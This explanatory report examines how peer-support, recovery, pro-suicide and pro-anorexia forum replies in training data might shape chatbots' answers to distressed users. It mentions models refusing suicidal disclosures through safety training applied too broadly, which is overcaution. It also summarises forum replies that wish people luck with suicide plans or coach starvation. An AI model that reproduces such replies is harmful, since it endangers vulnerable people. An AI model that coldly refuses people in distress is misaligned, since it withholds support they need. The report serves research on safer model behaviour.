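# How crisis conversation norms in pretraining data shape a model's behavior toward distressed users

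## What does it mean for a model to learn how to answer distress?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, much of it web pages. On some of those pages, people disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, and others reply. The replies vary a good deal between online communities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, now receive similar disclosures every day. Whether they pick up the habits of the people who replied in those older conversations is an open question in AI safety, and the answer affects what developers should do with such text.

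Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Food Noise & False Safety* that training text may include communities that normalise or encourage disordered eating, so a model may repeat those practices or present them as ordinary nutrition advice. Their experiment measured the replies of three finished models but did not examine the training data, so it did not test their argument about where the replies come from.

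Crisis conversations make up a tiny share of chatbot use but involve many people. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 800 million regular users, which would make about 1.2 million people a week. This estimate is rough because the two figures date from different months and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that far more people, over 300 million a week, ask health questions of any kind, including questions about lab results and upcoming appointments.

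### From predicting text to answering a person

If someone wrote "I can't see the point any more, and I haven't told anyone" on a web page, many different replies could plausibly follow. Another person might describe a winter when they felt the same. Others might post only a helpline number, or ask how long this has been going on and whether anything happened today. Someone might also agree that things are hopeless.

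Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model guesses such continuations. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, so it is large when the model gives a very low probability to something that people do write. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

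Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a corpus held a thousand posts much like the invented one, and that 500 of them drew a personal story, 250 a referral, 200 a question and 50 an agreement that things are hopeless. The model with the lowest average penalty would then give the four kinds of reply probabilities close to 50, 25, 20 and 5 percent. The penalty depends on how well the model predicts what people wrote, regardless of whether the reply was kind or cruel. Real pages also carry cues, such as the forum's name or its members' slang, that shift these proportions, so the model can reply differently to the same sentence under different page headings.

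Researchers call the model this stage produces a base model. It continues documents and has no settled role as an assistant. After the invented post, it may produce a reply, but it may just as well produce a second despairing post or the rest of a web page. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter phase, called midtraining, which uses selected, higher-quality data. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and only the data mixture changes. Because the phase is short, a set of documents that would be a negligible share of the main corpus can be a noticeable share of the midtraining data.

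Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example replies, on pairs of replies with one marked as better, or with a numerical reward for good answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses to mental-health messages while others rated responses from different models. When several clinicians judged the same replies, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly unsettled.

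Forum conversations can also be used at this stage. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for people who give mental-health support, takes replies from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support community on Reddit, and uses other members' engagement to choose the preferred reply in a thread. It then applies direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The forum therefore supplies a standard of quality as well as text to imitate, while in pretraining it supplies only the text.

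For the invented post, post-training moves probability away from agreeing with hopelessness and towards the referral, the question or a mix of the two. Because it adjusts probabilities that pretraining has already set, the content of the pretraining corpus might still matter afterwards.

### Norms, defaults and the manner of a reply

A conversational norm is a community's shared expectation about how to answer a certain kind of message. Members of one community might find it cold to reply with only a hotline number, while members of another might think that saying anything more oversteps. A model can learn these expectations only indirectly, from the replies that people posted and moderators left up.

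A model's default is the range of replies it tends to give when neither the user nor the developer has specified how it should respond. It is a range because chatbots usually choose their words at random, according to the probabilities described above. If a model gives a referral seven times in ten and asks a question the other three, both replies are part of its default. A single test can therefore miss a harmful reply.

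The default reply is also only part of what a user sees. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) separate three layers: the model, the product around it, and the company's policies. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for example, has a classifier for suicide and self-harm that triggers a crisis banner. The banner would appear regardless of what was in the pretraining data. Anyone who tests a consumer app therefore measures the model and the product together, and only the model's part of the result can be evidence about the effects of training data.

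How a model replies is also distinct from what facts it can state. A model may list the warning signs of suicide correctly and give the right helpline number, yet still be dismissive. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that, by clinical standards, a system that ends the conversation and displays a crisis number has not necessarily given adequate support, and that how it makes the referral matters as much as the referral itself. A reply can also sound warm but withdraw from the person by no longer inviting them to keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) describes an open-source model that nearly always expressed empathy but was unlikely to invite further conversation.

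*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to separating manner from knowledge. Eight post-trained models received the same disclosures, including 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, under four conditions. In the first, the model received only the post. The second added labels for what the post expressed, such as loneliness or suicidal intent. The third instead added a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging what the person has said, checking their immediate safety and helping them towards support. The fourth added both the labels and the protocol. A separate model, which was not told the condition, then checked each reply against a list of 29 faults.

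Telling the models what they were looking at made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, and in some cases the replies got worse. The protocol lowered both risk and refusal throughout. Without any help, the models mainly failed by not attending to what the person had disclosed. Goel and colleagues also suppressed refusal in two of the models by removing the pattern of internal activity associated with it. This again increased engagement without reliably improving safety. The study changed prompts rather than training, and its judge was a language model, but it still gives good reason to doubt that a model will answer despair well just because it recognises it.

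The distinction between what a model knows about distress and how it replies affects the choice of remedy. Filtering removes documents or passages from a corpus before training, which takes out facts and manner together. A model that never saw a crisis thread might not learn to agree with hopelessness, but it might also not learn the oblique phrases people use to hint that they are in danger. Reweighting changes how often each kind of text appears, so it could favour one manner of reply while keeping some of the other text. Post-training on example replies mostly changes manner and leaves much of the underlying knowledge intact.

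### Three links in a chain

For crisis conversation in pretraining to shape a chatbot's default reply, three things have to be true:

1. The corpus contains distinct norms. Enough crisis conversation gets through collection and cleaning, and the communities it comes from answer distress in recognisably different ways.
2. The base model reproduces those norms. Given a disclosure, it continues in the manner of one of the communities, and not in some generic voice picked up from novels, magazine advice or helpline websites.
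3. The norms survive post-training. Two assistants with the same post-training but different crisis talk in pretraining would still answer a distressed user differently.

The thesis fails if any one of these claims is false. If post-training overwrote everything, for instance, a chatbot's habits would come from the clinicians' examples and the developer's rules, and cleaning up the pretraining corpus would be misplaced effort. Some evidence supports this for one habit, refusal. Goel and colleagues found signs that models refuse suicidal disclosures through the same internal pattern they use to refuse harmful requests. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, so a cold reply to a desperate person may come more from safety training applied too broadly than from forum posts in the pretraining data.

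In a direct test, researchers would pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in their crisis conversation, give both the same post-training, and send both the same disclosures. Clinicians would then rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026, two for this experiment and two for similar designs, found no such study. One may exist elsewhere, since the searches did not cover PubMed, the index of medical literature, or the open web. For now, the available evidence comes from experiments that share only some features of this design.

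In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that a model can take up a community's norms. They sorted Twitter users who discussed dieting and body image into six communities and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3, an open model from Meta, on up to 10,000 tweets from each. They then gave each copy an eating-disorder screening questionnaire. The copy tuned on a community that promotes eating disorders gave answers that indicated high risk, while the copy tuned on critics of diet culture gave answers that indicated the lowest risk. A few thousand short posts were enough to transmit an outlook. But fine-tuning concentrated one community's posts late in training, whereas pretraining would scatter them among everything else on the web. Tweets about one's own body also differ from replies to someone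 in distress.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a more closely related subject in *Aligning with Lived Experience*. They collected 4,455 Reddit posts from people seeking mental-health support and post-trained three small models on the advice other members gave. Before this training, the models recommended self-soothing and reframing for nearly everything. Afterwards, they strongly favoured practical steps to solve the problem and offered less help with the emotion itself. In Qwen 3-4B, one of the three, the share of suggestions that matched the community's advice rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Training on peer-support replies can evidently change what a model advises. It is harder to tell from this design whether it also changes the model's manner, because GPT-4.1 first condensed the comments on each post into a single coherent reply, which presumably removed much of the original voice.

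*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides strong evidence, on a different topic, that the effects of pretraining data can survive post-training. It varied how much text about the behaviour of AI systems went into pretraining, then gave every model identical post-training. The model with an unfiltered corpus still behaved badly in 34% of test cases, compared with 9% for the model whose corpus had extra text about well-behaved AI. However, a model with extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Pretraining data can therefore have a lasting effect without the model copying it, so a corpus that contains bad replies to distressed users will not necessarily produce an assistant that gives bad replies.

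Researchers can also work backwards from finished models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions from three model families to find out which stage of training produced the models' own distress-like outbursts, rather than their replies to distressed people. Because base models handle chat formatting badly, the experiment gave both versions the same opening of a response and scored only what each wrote next. In Google's Gemma, post-training amplified the outbursts. The method would carry over to suicidal disclosures with little change. It can show whether a habit came from pretraining or post-training, but not which documents in the corpus were responsible.

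Researchers don't need a trained model to test the claim that the corpus contains distinct norms. They can read how different communities answer the people who write to them, and count how many of those pages reach a training corpus.

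## How do people reply in peer-support and recovery communities?

Someone who writes about suicide on a peer-support forum usually gets a few short replies. For *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025), Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues collected 59,607 posts and 149,144 comments written on r/SuicideWatch between May 2023 and February 2024, or about two and a half comments per post. The average post was 151 words long and the average comment was 22, enough for a sentence of sympathy and perhaps a question.

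The number of comments per post varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.7, more than three times the mean, so a few posts must have drawn long threads while many drew little or nothing. Silence is an ordinary response on a forum, where members with nothing to offer can scroll past, but it leaves no text for a model to imitate. Many of the people who do reply are in trouble themselves. The user counts for r/SuicideWatch imply that about four in ten commenters had also written a post, although some of them may have commented only in their own threads.

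Even a few replies can matter to the person who posted. One participant in *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* described posting about wanting to die and hearing back from three people straight away. Some of them had similar stories, and the participant felt listened to.

### Three ways of showing empathy

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) worked with clinical psychologists to adapt rating scales from face-to-face therapy for measuring empathy in peer-support replies. They score each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three scales, for a maximum total of 6.

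The first scale is emotional reaction, which means expressing warmth or concern. If someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at a feeling, while "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names one. The second scale is interpretation, which means showing an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak, while "This must be terrifying" is strong, as is a reply in which the writer describes having similar attacks. The third scale is exploration, which means asking about something the post left out. "What happened?" is weak, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

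A reply that only gives advice or information scores zero on all three, as does an abusive one, so a low score doesn't mean that a reply was useless.

Eight trained annotators scored 10,143 pairs of a post and a reply. Of these, 7,062 came from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and 3,081 from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their counts give these shares:

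| Kind of empathy | Platform | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | TalkLife | 51.8% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| Emotional reaction | Reddit | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Interpretation | TalkLife | 78.3% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| Interpretation | Reddit | 53.4% | 3.7% | 42.9% |
| Exploration | TalkLife | 72.7% | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| Exploration | Reddit | 84.4% | 3.4% | 12.2% |

Few people named their own feelings about what they had read, and most asked no questions. Strong interpretation was more than twice as common on Reddit as on TalkLife, whose members more often offered a light word of comfort. Strong interpretation includes both telling one's own story and naming the other person's feeling, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the Reddit figure. Still, the measurable difference in habits between two places that both exist for mutual support is some evidence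 for the first step in the argument, that a corpus contains distinct norms.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife. The average total score was 1.09 out of 6. Members didn't improve with practice. Over three years, their scores for emotional reactions fell by 36%, while their scores for interpretation and exploration hardly changed.

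The people who had asked for support liked strongly empathic replies 45% more often than replies without empathy. But replies that strongly explored their situation by asking questions drew 44% fewer likes than replies with no exploration, though 47% more answers. *LLUMI* uses reactions on r/SuicideWatch to decide which replies a model should learn from. If Reddit users behave the same way, selecting replies by votes would teach a model to ask fewer questions, while selecting them by the number of answers would teach it to ask more.

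### Advice that nobody asked for

The empathy scores leave out most of what else members talk about. Whitlock, Powers and Eckenrode (2006) covered a wider range of topics in *The Virtual Cutting Edge*, an older study of self-injury message boards. They found 406 boards and coded 3,219 posts from some of the busiest over two months, though the paper gives the number of boards coded as ten in one place and six in another. They counted opening posts and replies together, and a post could fall under several headings.

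Informal support was the largest category, at 28.3% of posts. It included welcomes to new members and suggestions to relax and breathe slowly. Another 19.5% discussed what had set off an episode, most often a conflict with someone important to the writer. Concealment came up in 9.1%, the feeling of being addicted in 8.9%, and professional help in 7.1%. Another 6.2% requested or described techniques.

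Referral, a chatbot's stock answer to a disclosure, was a minor theme. Of the 229 posts about professional help, 44% expressed a positive attitude to therapy and 19% were negative or actively discouraged it. The positive posts made up about 3% of all posts. If today's forums are similar, a model that answers every disclosure with a helpline number probably did not learn to do so from them. But the boards are twenty years old, and Whitlock and colleagues deliberately favoured those with light moderation, where more of the risky material would still be visible.

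A second study covered 50 posts by each of 60 frequent posters. Members who offered more informal support also suggested formal treatment more often (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Those who shared techniques more often also tended to discourage others from telling anyone about their self-injury (0.33). These boards therefore contained at least two styles of reply, so a model could only partly predict the next post from a board's name.

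SharpTalk, a UK research forum, gives more detail on how members come to agree on a way of replying. Its organisers used announcements on existing self-harm forums to recruit 77 young people who self-harmed, and they also recruited 18 health professionals and final-year students. According to *Using Metrics to Describe the Participative Stances of Members Within Discussion Forums*, one of the three forums had 34 young people and no professionals, while the other two included five and thirteen professionals. Each forum had a room for crises, one for debate and one for anything else.

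The forum was meant to help young people and professionals learn from each other. Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2017) report in *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour* that the professionals took little active part, citing a lack of confidence, their workload and worries about their duty of care. The young people largely made the rules themselves. According to Dyson, Hartling and colleagues (2016) in *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use*, the young people were more likely than the moderators to respond when someone broke an expectation and to give health advice. They had all come from other forums, so they may have brought some of these expectations with them.

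Members tended to give unasked-for advice that was mundane and safe. When people did ask for advice, they often went on to ask for empathy, and they would acknowledge a suggestion and then turn it down. Dyson and colleagues connect this with the value that self-harm forums put on being authentic, since a problem that a stranger could solve in one line might not look like a real problem. On this reading, suggesting a hot bath or an early night helps by showing that somebody read the post, and it hardly matters whether the person takes the advice. Such threads would give a model plenty of examples of advice, but it might not learn that the advice serves this purpose.

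Members also worded their replies gently. They hedged, added disclaimers and approached difficult points indirectly, apparently to avoid seeming to threaten someone already vulnerable. They also treated self-harm as routine and passed on suggestions for doing it "safely". In another forum that Dyson and colleagues reviewed, on the basis of 65 posts, replies to descriptions of self-harm tended to play down its seriousness. Supportive communities can therefore play down self-harm, as do communities that set out to normalise it, and a filter that checks only for hostile or encouraging language would miss this.

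Members ask one another medical questions. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) counts 102 passages on treating wounds, fear of infection and getting through daily life after an episode, and suggests that members may see one another as authorities because of their experience.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the SharpTalk findings. Dyson and colleagues gave two of the main papers full marks for method, while Marchant and colleagues, using a different checklist, rated the same two as low quality. The participants were study volunteers, and 95% were female. The findings describe believable habits but don't show how common those habits are elsewhere.

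### Posted rules and recovery norms

Larger communities write down some of their expectations. Shimgekar and colleagues report that r/SuicideWatch, which had over 516,000 members and eight active moderators in February 2025, forbids harmful responses, tough love, guilt-tripping, trolling and the promotion of suicide. It also advises members against recommending particular therapies, medications or self-help strategies. These rules steer commenters towards keeping the person company rather than fixing the problem. Chandra and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained models on advice from Reddit posts about mental health, where practical steps dominated. Knowing that training data came from Reddit is therefore not enough to predict what a model will absorb from it.

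Rules shape a corpus mainly through what moderators remove. If they delete a cruel comment before a web crawler copies it, no model will train on it. Some of what remains is still bleak. Shimgekar and colleagues separately examined the 1,508 posts that their software classified as highest risk because the writer seemed to be isolated, to feel like a burden and to have lost some fear of death. The replies to these posts were distinctly pessimistic. Commenters described their own suicide attempts, and one wrote that they firmly believed life was not worth it. Another commenter disclosed an attempt more carefully, refusing to promise that things get better in general and saying only that they had improved since the commenter's own last attempt.

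Recovery communities, which organise around stopping a behaviour, have some customs of their own, most visibly the announcement of milestones. On the boards that Whitlock and colleagues read, the writers of 120 posts (nearly 4% of the total) said how long they had gone without self-injury. Such announcements invite congratulations, which would rarely suit a post from someone in crisis.

Some communities also protect readers from details that might set off an episode. Whitlock and colleagues studied ten boards and found that moderators blocked posts with such details on one, labelled them as possible triggers on five, and did nothing on four. Blocked posts are missing from training data, but labelled posts remain, so a model can learn both the post and the warning attached to it. Not all ten were recovery boards, so these counts don't establish how common either practice is where members share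 the aim of stopping.

Recovery norms also bring obligations. SharpTalk members felt they would let the others down if they harmed themselves after being encouraged not to. This feeling may stop some people from self-harming, but it may also keep others from admitting a relapse. In one survey that Dyson and colleagues include, 41.8% of respondents said belonging to an online group had reduced their self-harm, but this figure is self-reported and excludes people who had left.

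### Do some replies help more than others?

Knowing which peer replies helped would be useful if a model is going to learn from them. Two research teams tried to find this out by studying the recipients' later posts.

In *Helping or Hurting?*, Soldaini, Walsh and colleagues (2018) studied threads on ReachOut.com, a support forum, in which the first post suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. They checked whether the same person's last post in the thread still did. Human annotators had labelled only 1,227 of the 64,079 posts, which yielded 42 usable threads, so the team labelled the rest with an existing classifier. This gave them 1,040 threads, with an average of 6.6 replies from just under five people.

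They then trained a model to predict the final label from the language of the thread. The best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.69. This score averages performance over both outcomes, so always guessing the more common one would have scored only 0.43.

Threads were more likely to end with a safer last post when the replies mentioned home, family, religion, school or counselling, or had a positive tone. They were less likely to when the replies contained swearing or sexual language, or mentioned money or weight loss. But when the distressed person mentioned family, the thread was more likely to end badly. Soldaini and colleagues read 20 of these threads and found that the posters mostly wrote about family because they could not get on with them, while the people who replied brought up family to remind them that someone loved them. Such reminders can easily turn into guilt-tripping, which r/SuicideWatch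 forbids, and a model would have to learn the difference from tone.

De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017), in *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, studied 440 Reddit users who posted in mental-health groups between February and August 2014 and then posted in r/SuicideWatch for the first time in the following three months. They compared these users with 440 others who posted in the same groups but not in r/SuicideWatch during that time.

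Their method treats each word or two-word phrase in a comment like a drug being tested. For each phrase, a program estimates how likely each user was to receive it, based on everything the user had written and received beforehand. The researchers then sort users into ten bands of similar likelihood. Within each band, they compare the share of users who later posted in r/SuicideWatch between those who received the phrase and those who did not. The estimated effect is the weighted average of these differences. They repeated this for 11,278 words and phrases.

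Esteem support, which expresses respect for the person and confidence in their abilities, was associated with a lower chance of posting there later. So was network support, which conveys that the person belongs among people with similar experiences. To the researchers' surprise, phrases of interpersonal acknowledgement were associated with a higher chance. "Stay strong" also had an unfavourable estimate at an early stage of the analysis.

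The two studies partly agree. In the ReachOut threads, replies containing "proud", "value" or "dreams" tended to go with a safer ending. These words resemble esteem support, but single words added almost nothing to the accuracy of predictions about how threads ended.

Neither study can show that the replies caused the change. People fit their words to the person they are replying to, so a commenter may write "stay strong" because the post already sounds desperate. De Choudhury and Kıcıman adjust for what earlier posts and comments reveal, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for what nobody wrote down. In their data, users who later posted in r/SuicideWatch had received about 141 comments each, compared with 95 for the others. The more likely explanation is that people in a worse state post more and draw more replies, not that support does harm.

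On ReachOut, some posters moved between risk and safety without any meaningful exchange with the people who replied. They may have read other threads, received private messages or had a better evening. Suicidal crises are often brief, so some people would have sounded better by their last post regardless of the replies.

Both outcomes are also indirect measures of how a person was doing. A calm last post may come from someone who has stopped confiding, and a first post in r/SuicideWatch may come from someone who has finally decided to ask for help.

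### What only a peer can offer

Some of these habits would suit a chatbot well enough, such as naming a feeling, asking a specific question and avoiding tough love, but others depend on who is writing.

A forum comment can be 22 words long because other people will add theirs. One member offers sympathy, another asks what happened, and a third mentions a counsellor. Someone who writes to a chatbot gets a single reply, so a model that copied the typical comment would give them only part of what a thread provides. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had the opposite problem when Shimgekar and colleagues gave it 2,000 posts from r/SuicideWatch. Its replies averaged 235 words, against 55 for the human comments in that comparison, and were more formal and much more alike.

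Peers also promise to be around tomorrow, and they expect support in return when they have a bad day themselves. Not wanting to let the group down depends on there being people who would mind. If a chatbot used the same words, it would pressure the user not to disappoint a group that doesn't exist. Peers also share practical tips on looking after an injury. Other members know these come from someone's experience and can give them less weight, but a user may take the same tips from a chatbot as medical advice.

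Saying "I have felt the same" is one of the main things peers offer each other, and it is the hardest habit to carry over to a language model. Under the scoring rules of Sharma and colleagues, such a statement gets the top score for interpretation. A model that writes that it has panic attacks too is making a false statement, yet a developer who used those scores to select training examples would reward it. Network support poses the same difficulty because it comforts people through belonging among others who have been through something similar. A model can truthfully tell a user that many people have described this feeling and can point to places where they talk to one another. Studies of human forums cannot determine whether that comforts anyone as much as hearing "me too" from a stranger.

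## How do communities that accept or encourage self-harm reply?

Some online communities regard suicide as a choice that others should respect, or treat an eating disorder as a way of life rather than an illness. Researchers usually call them pro-suicide or pro-anorexia communities, although members of pro-suicide communities often prefer "pro-choice". Much of what members write resembles posts on a peer-support forum. They express sympathy, tell their own stories and welcome newcomers. The main difference is that they also approve of suicide or disordered eating, and the approval may take up only a few words of a friendly reply.

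### Respecting the choice

The main argument on pro-suicide websites is that people have a right to end their own lives. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a research review by Durkee, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2011), reports that the people who run these sites see society and its institutions as a threat to that right. Anyone who argues for staying alive can then seem to threaten it too.

In *Representing suicide*, Marsh, Winter and Marzano (2021) studied 55 threads on a pro-choice suicide forum, typically with 14 to 30 comments each, and 199 Reddit posts with 1,228 comments. When someone on the forum disclosed a plan, members usually expressed sympathy and understanding, hoped the person would find peace with whatever they chose, and wished them good luck. Reddit users were also sympathetic, but they asked the person to talk about what was wrong and tried to offer some hope.

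In both places, people objected to plans that might traumatise a bystander. On the forum, they often pleaded with the person to choose another method. Although considerate towards bystanders, these replies are dangerous to the person reading them. Marsh and colleagues selected threads about one method, so the threads may not be typical of the forum.

Empathy scores could easily fail to distinguish these communities from supportive ones. A reply that expressed sorrow and understanding would score high on the scales of Sharma and colleagues, even if it then wished the person luck with their suicide plan. A developer who chose training examples by such scores could end up choosing pro-suicide replies.

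Westerlund (2013), in *Talking Suicide*, describes a rougher mix of replies in a Swedish chat room linked to a pro-suicide website. Westerlund followed the room for three months in 2008 without posting, and analysed two hours of conversation from each of 22 days. When they heard of an attempt, participants often asked how the person had done it, why it had failed and whether the person would try again. Sometimes they urged people on, while others told people to get help or to stay alive.

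Participants also distinguished insiders from outsiders. One asked why anyone who wasn't thinking about suicide would be there, and another called psychologists robots who repeat things from books. In a community like this, recommending a professional can mark the writer as someone who doesn't understand. A model that learned to reply this way might steer people away from treatment while sounding loyal to them.

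Even here, some participants objected, telling others that their plans did not sound thought through or that suicide was selfish. Westerlund suggests that being called selfish may deter some people, but one participant wrote that it did not apply to them because nobody cared anyway. A reply that argues against suicide therefore does not necessarily come from a supportive community.

### One thread, before and after a death

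People also encourage suicide on forums that have no shared position on it. Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman (2015), in *Case study of posts before and after a suicide*, analysed 638 posts from a thread on a large general Swedish forum known for defending free speech. In October 2010, a 21-year-old man wrote there that he intended to end his life, and he did so a little over an hour later.

The thread had 30 posts by then, nine of them his own. Of the 21 replies, seven encouraged him and two taunted him by suggesting he was faking. Another seven, written by three people, tried to dissuade him or asked about his life. The first reply wished him luck, and the second said things could only get better. He wrote that he was starting to change his mind and so had to hurry, which Westerlund and colleagues take as a sign that the supportive posts may have affected him. Some members traced his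 connection and called the emergency services, who arrived too late.

The researchers then coded the 608 posts that people wrote during and after his death, before a moderator closed the thread that afternoon. Each percentage covers only the posts that addressed the question:

- Of 344 posts that expressed an attitude to the suicide, 49% called it tragic or shocking, and 24% found it exciting, interesting or funny.
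- Of 95 posts about prevention, 62% said someone could have stopped it, and 38% said nobody could or should interfere. The moderator also thought that people should not interfere.
- Of 110 posts about responsibility, 49% blamed other participants.
- Of 470 posts about whether the death was real, 10% still called it a fake.

Much of the argument for a right to die appeared on a forum that was not set up to promote it. The forum's members were also used to hoaxes, and their habitual distrust influenced their replies. A model could learn from such a page to doubt people who say they are in danger, even if it never learned to encourage them to harm themselves.

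Only 21 of the 638 posts, or about 3%, were replies to someone who could still read them. A model trained on this page could learn mostly how people argue about a suicide afterwards. The page is also a single, extreme thread, so its proportions don't show how often forum members encourage suicide.

### Half a million comments under one post

Wang, Yu and Tian (2018), in *Exploring Behavior of People with Suicidal Ideation*, studied a much larger gathering on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. After a student died by suicide in 2012, people kept commenting under the student's last post, and by early 2017 about 160,000 users had left about 560,000 comments. They identified 4,489 comments that explicitly expressed suicidal thoughts. These came from 3,039 people, 75% of whom were women, compared with 65% of the other users.

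In 73.5% of these comments, the writer only expressed suicidal thoughts. Writers expressed a fear of dying in 11.4%, looked for someone to die with in 6.8%, asked about methods in 5.9% and described an earlier attempt in 2.6%.

Wang and colleagues call this a suicidal community, although less than 1% of its comments were explicitly suicidal and fewer than 2% of its users wrote one. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers left out ambivalent comments, such as one from someone who wanted neither to live nor to die.

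Users who had more contact with suicidal members were more likely to express suicidal thoughts themselves (a correlation of 0.98). Wang and colleagues think that suicidal thoughts may spread through such contact. But people who already feel suicidal may also seek one another out, and someone's first comment about suicide may not be the first time they thought of it. The study can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues also coded what suicidal people wrote, rather than what others wrote back, so the study offers little evidence about how this community replies.

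### Praise and coaching in pro-anorexia groups

Members of pro-anorexia groups praise one another for endurance. They set weight goals, post their progress so others will hold them to it, and look for partners to support them while they eat very little. They also exchange advice on bearing hunger and hiding symptoms from the people who care for them. Their congratulations may be worded exactly like those for a milestone in a recovery community, so a reader has to know the goal to tell whether the praise is harmful.

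*Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Lerman, Karnati and colleagues, 2023) explains the appeal of these groups with a model of radicalisation that was originally about violent extremists. In this model, someone who feels humiliated or worthless needs to matter again. A narrative justifies extreme behaviour as the way to achieve this, and a network of like-minded people confirms the narrative and shuts out other views. In a pro-anorexia group, the need may come from shame about one's body, the narrative presents extreme dieting as an achievement, and members offer praise and friendship. If this model is right, the praise and friendship contribute to the harm by keeping people in the group.

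Lerman and colleagues collected 2.5 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders from October 2022 to March 2023. About 17% of the 83,883 accounts that used harmful terms named an eating-disorder or self-harm community in their profile, which suggests that these users saw membership as part of their identity. Joy was the most common emotion that software detected in the harmful tweets. Requests for a dieting partner or coach drew about one reply each, twice as many as a random sample of the tweets. The other kinds of harmful tweet averaged fewer than one reply, so a lot of this text is unanswered posts rather than conversation.

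These findings fit the model but barely test it, since the researchers did not follow individuals to see whether they became more extreme. Joyful wording may also reflect excitement about losing weight rather than support for another person. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish people with eating disorders from people who only discuss them, and that they have no evidence that joining such conversations makes anyone ill. But they argue that the groups may delay recovery by making disordered eating seem normal.

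### Twitter, Reddit and TikTok compared

In a follow-up, *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), Lerman, Chu and colleagues asked whether moderation makes a difference. They searched Twitter and TikTok with the same terms, and sampled up to 5,000 posts and 5,000 comments from each of 46 Reddit forums about fitness, dieting, eating disorders and mental health. The Twitter data cover the same months as the earlier paper's, so the two papers are not independent evidence about Twitter.

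| Platform | Moderation | Data | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Lax; searches still returned pro-anorexia posts in March 2023 | 2.6 million tweets | Openly pro-anorexia content in closed clusters |
| TikTok | Blocked some searches and showed help resources instead | 14,816 videos and 562,856 comments | More recovery content, linked to body positivity |
| Reddit | Volunteer moderators; a ban on pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018 | 178,272 posts and 218,139 comments | More recovery-oriented talk, linked to fitness and mental-health forums |

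The researchers grouped Twitter users by who retweeted whom, and had GPT-4 summarise 200 posts from each group. Four of the ten largest groups promoted eating disorders, and their members mostly retweeted people within those four groups. A fifth group criticised them as harmful.

Lerman and colleagues conclude that moderation reduces harmful content without taking away emotional support. The comparison can't fully establish this, because the platforms differ in many other ways and were sampled differently. Reddit had already banned the forums most like the Twitter groups, so the researchers could not sample them. Moderation may have changed what people wrote, or it may only have removed the worst of it. Either would leave less pro-anorexia text for a later web crawl to collect, although copies made before a ban may survive.

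By contrast, the emotional pattern was similar in the pro-anorexia groups, the group that criticised them and Reddit's eating-disorder forums. People posted about sadness, fear or anger, and the replies contained more joy and love. This is the clearest measured evidence that you can't tell from a reply's warmth which kind of community it came from.

Software that scores text for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, did no better. It often flagged critics of pro-anorexia groups because they swore and used insults. In eating-disorder and mental-health communities on both Twitter and Reddit, it also gave higher scores to opening posts than to replies. A developer who filtered a corpus by these scores might therefore remove critics' posts and some disclosures while keeping friendly replies that encourage starvation.

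A purpose-built classifier can do better. In their 2023 paper, Lerman and colleagues trained simple models to recognise harmful tweets with the hashtags removed, and the best reached about 87% accuracy. But half of the test tweets were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. If one text in a hundred were harmful and the classifier were right 87% of the time on both harmful and harmless texts, only about 6% of the texts it flagged would be harmful. The test also did not measure how well the models could tell encouragement from recovery talk, because the harmless tweets were a random sample from the wider collection on diet and fitness.

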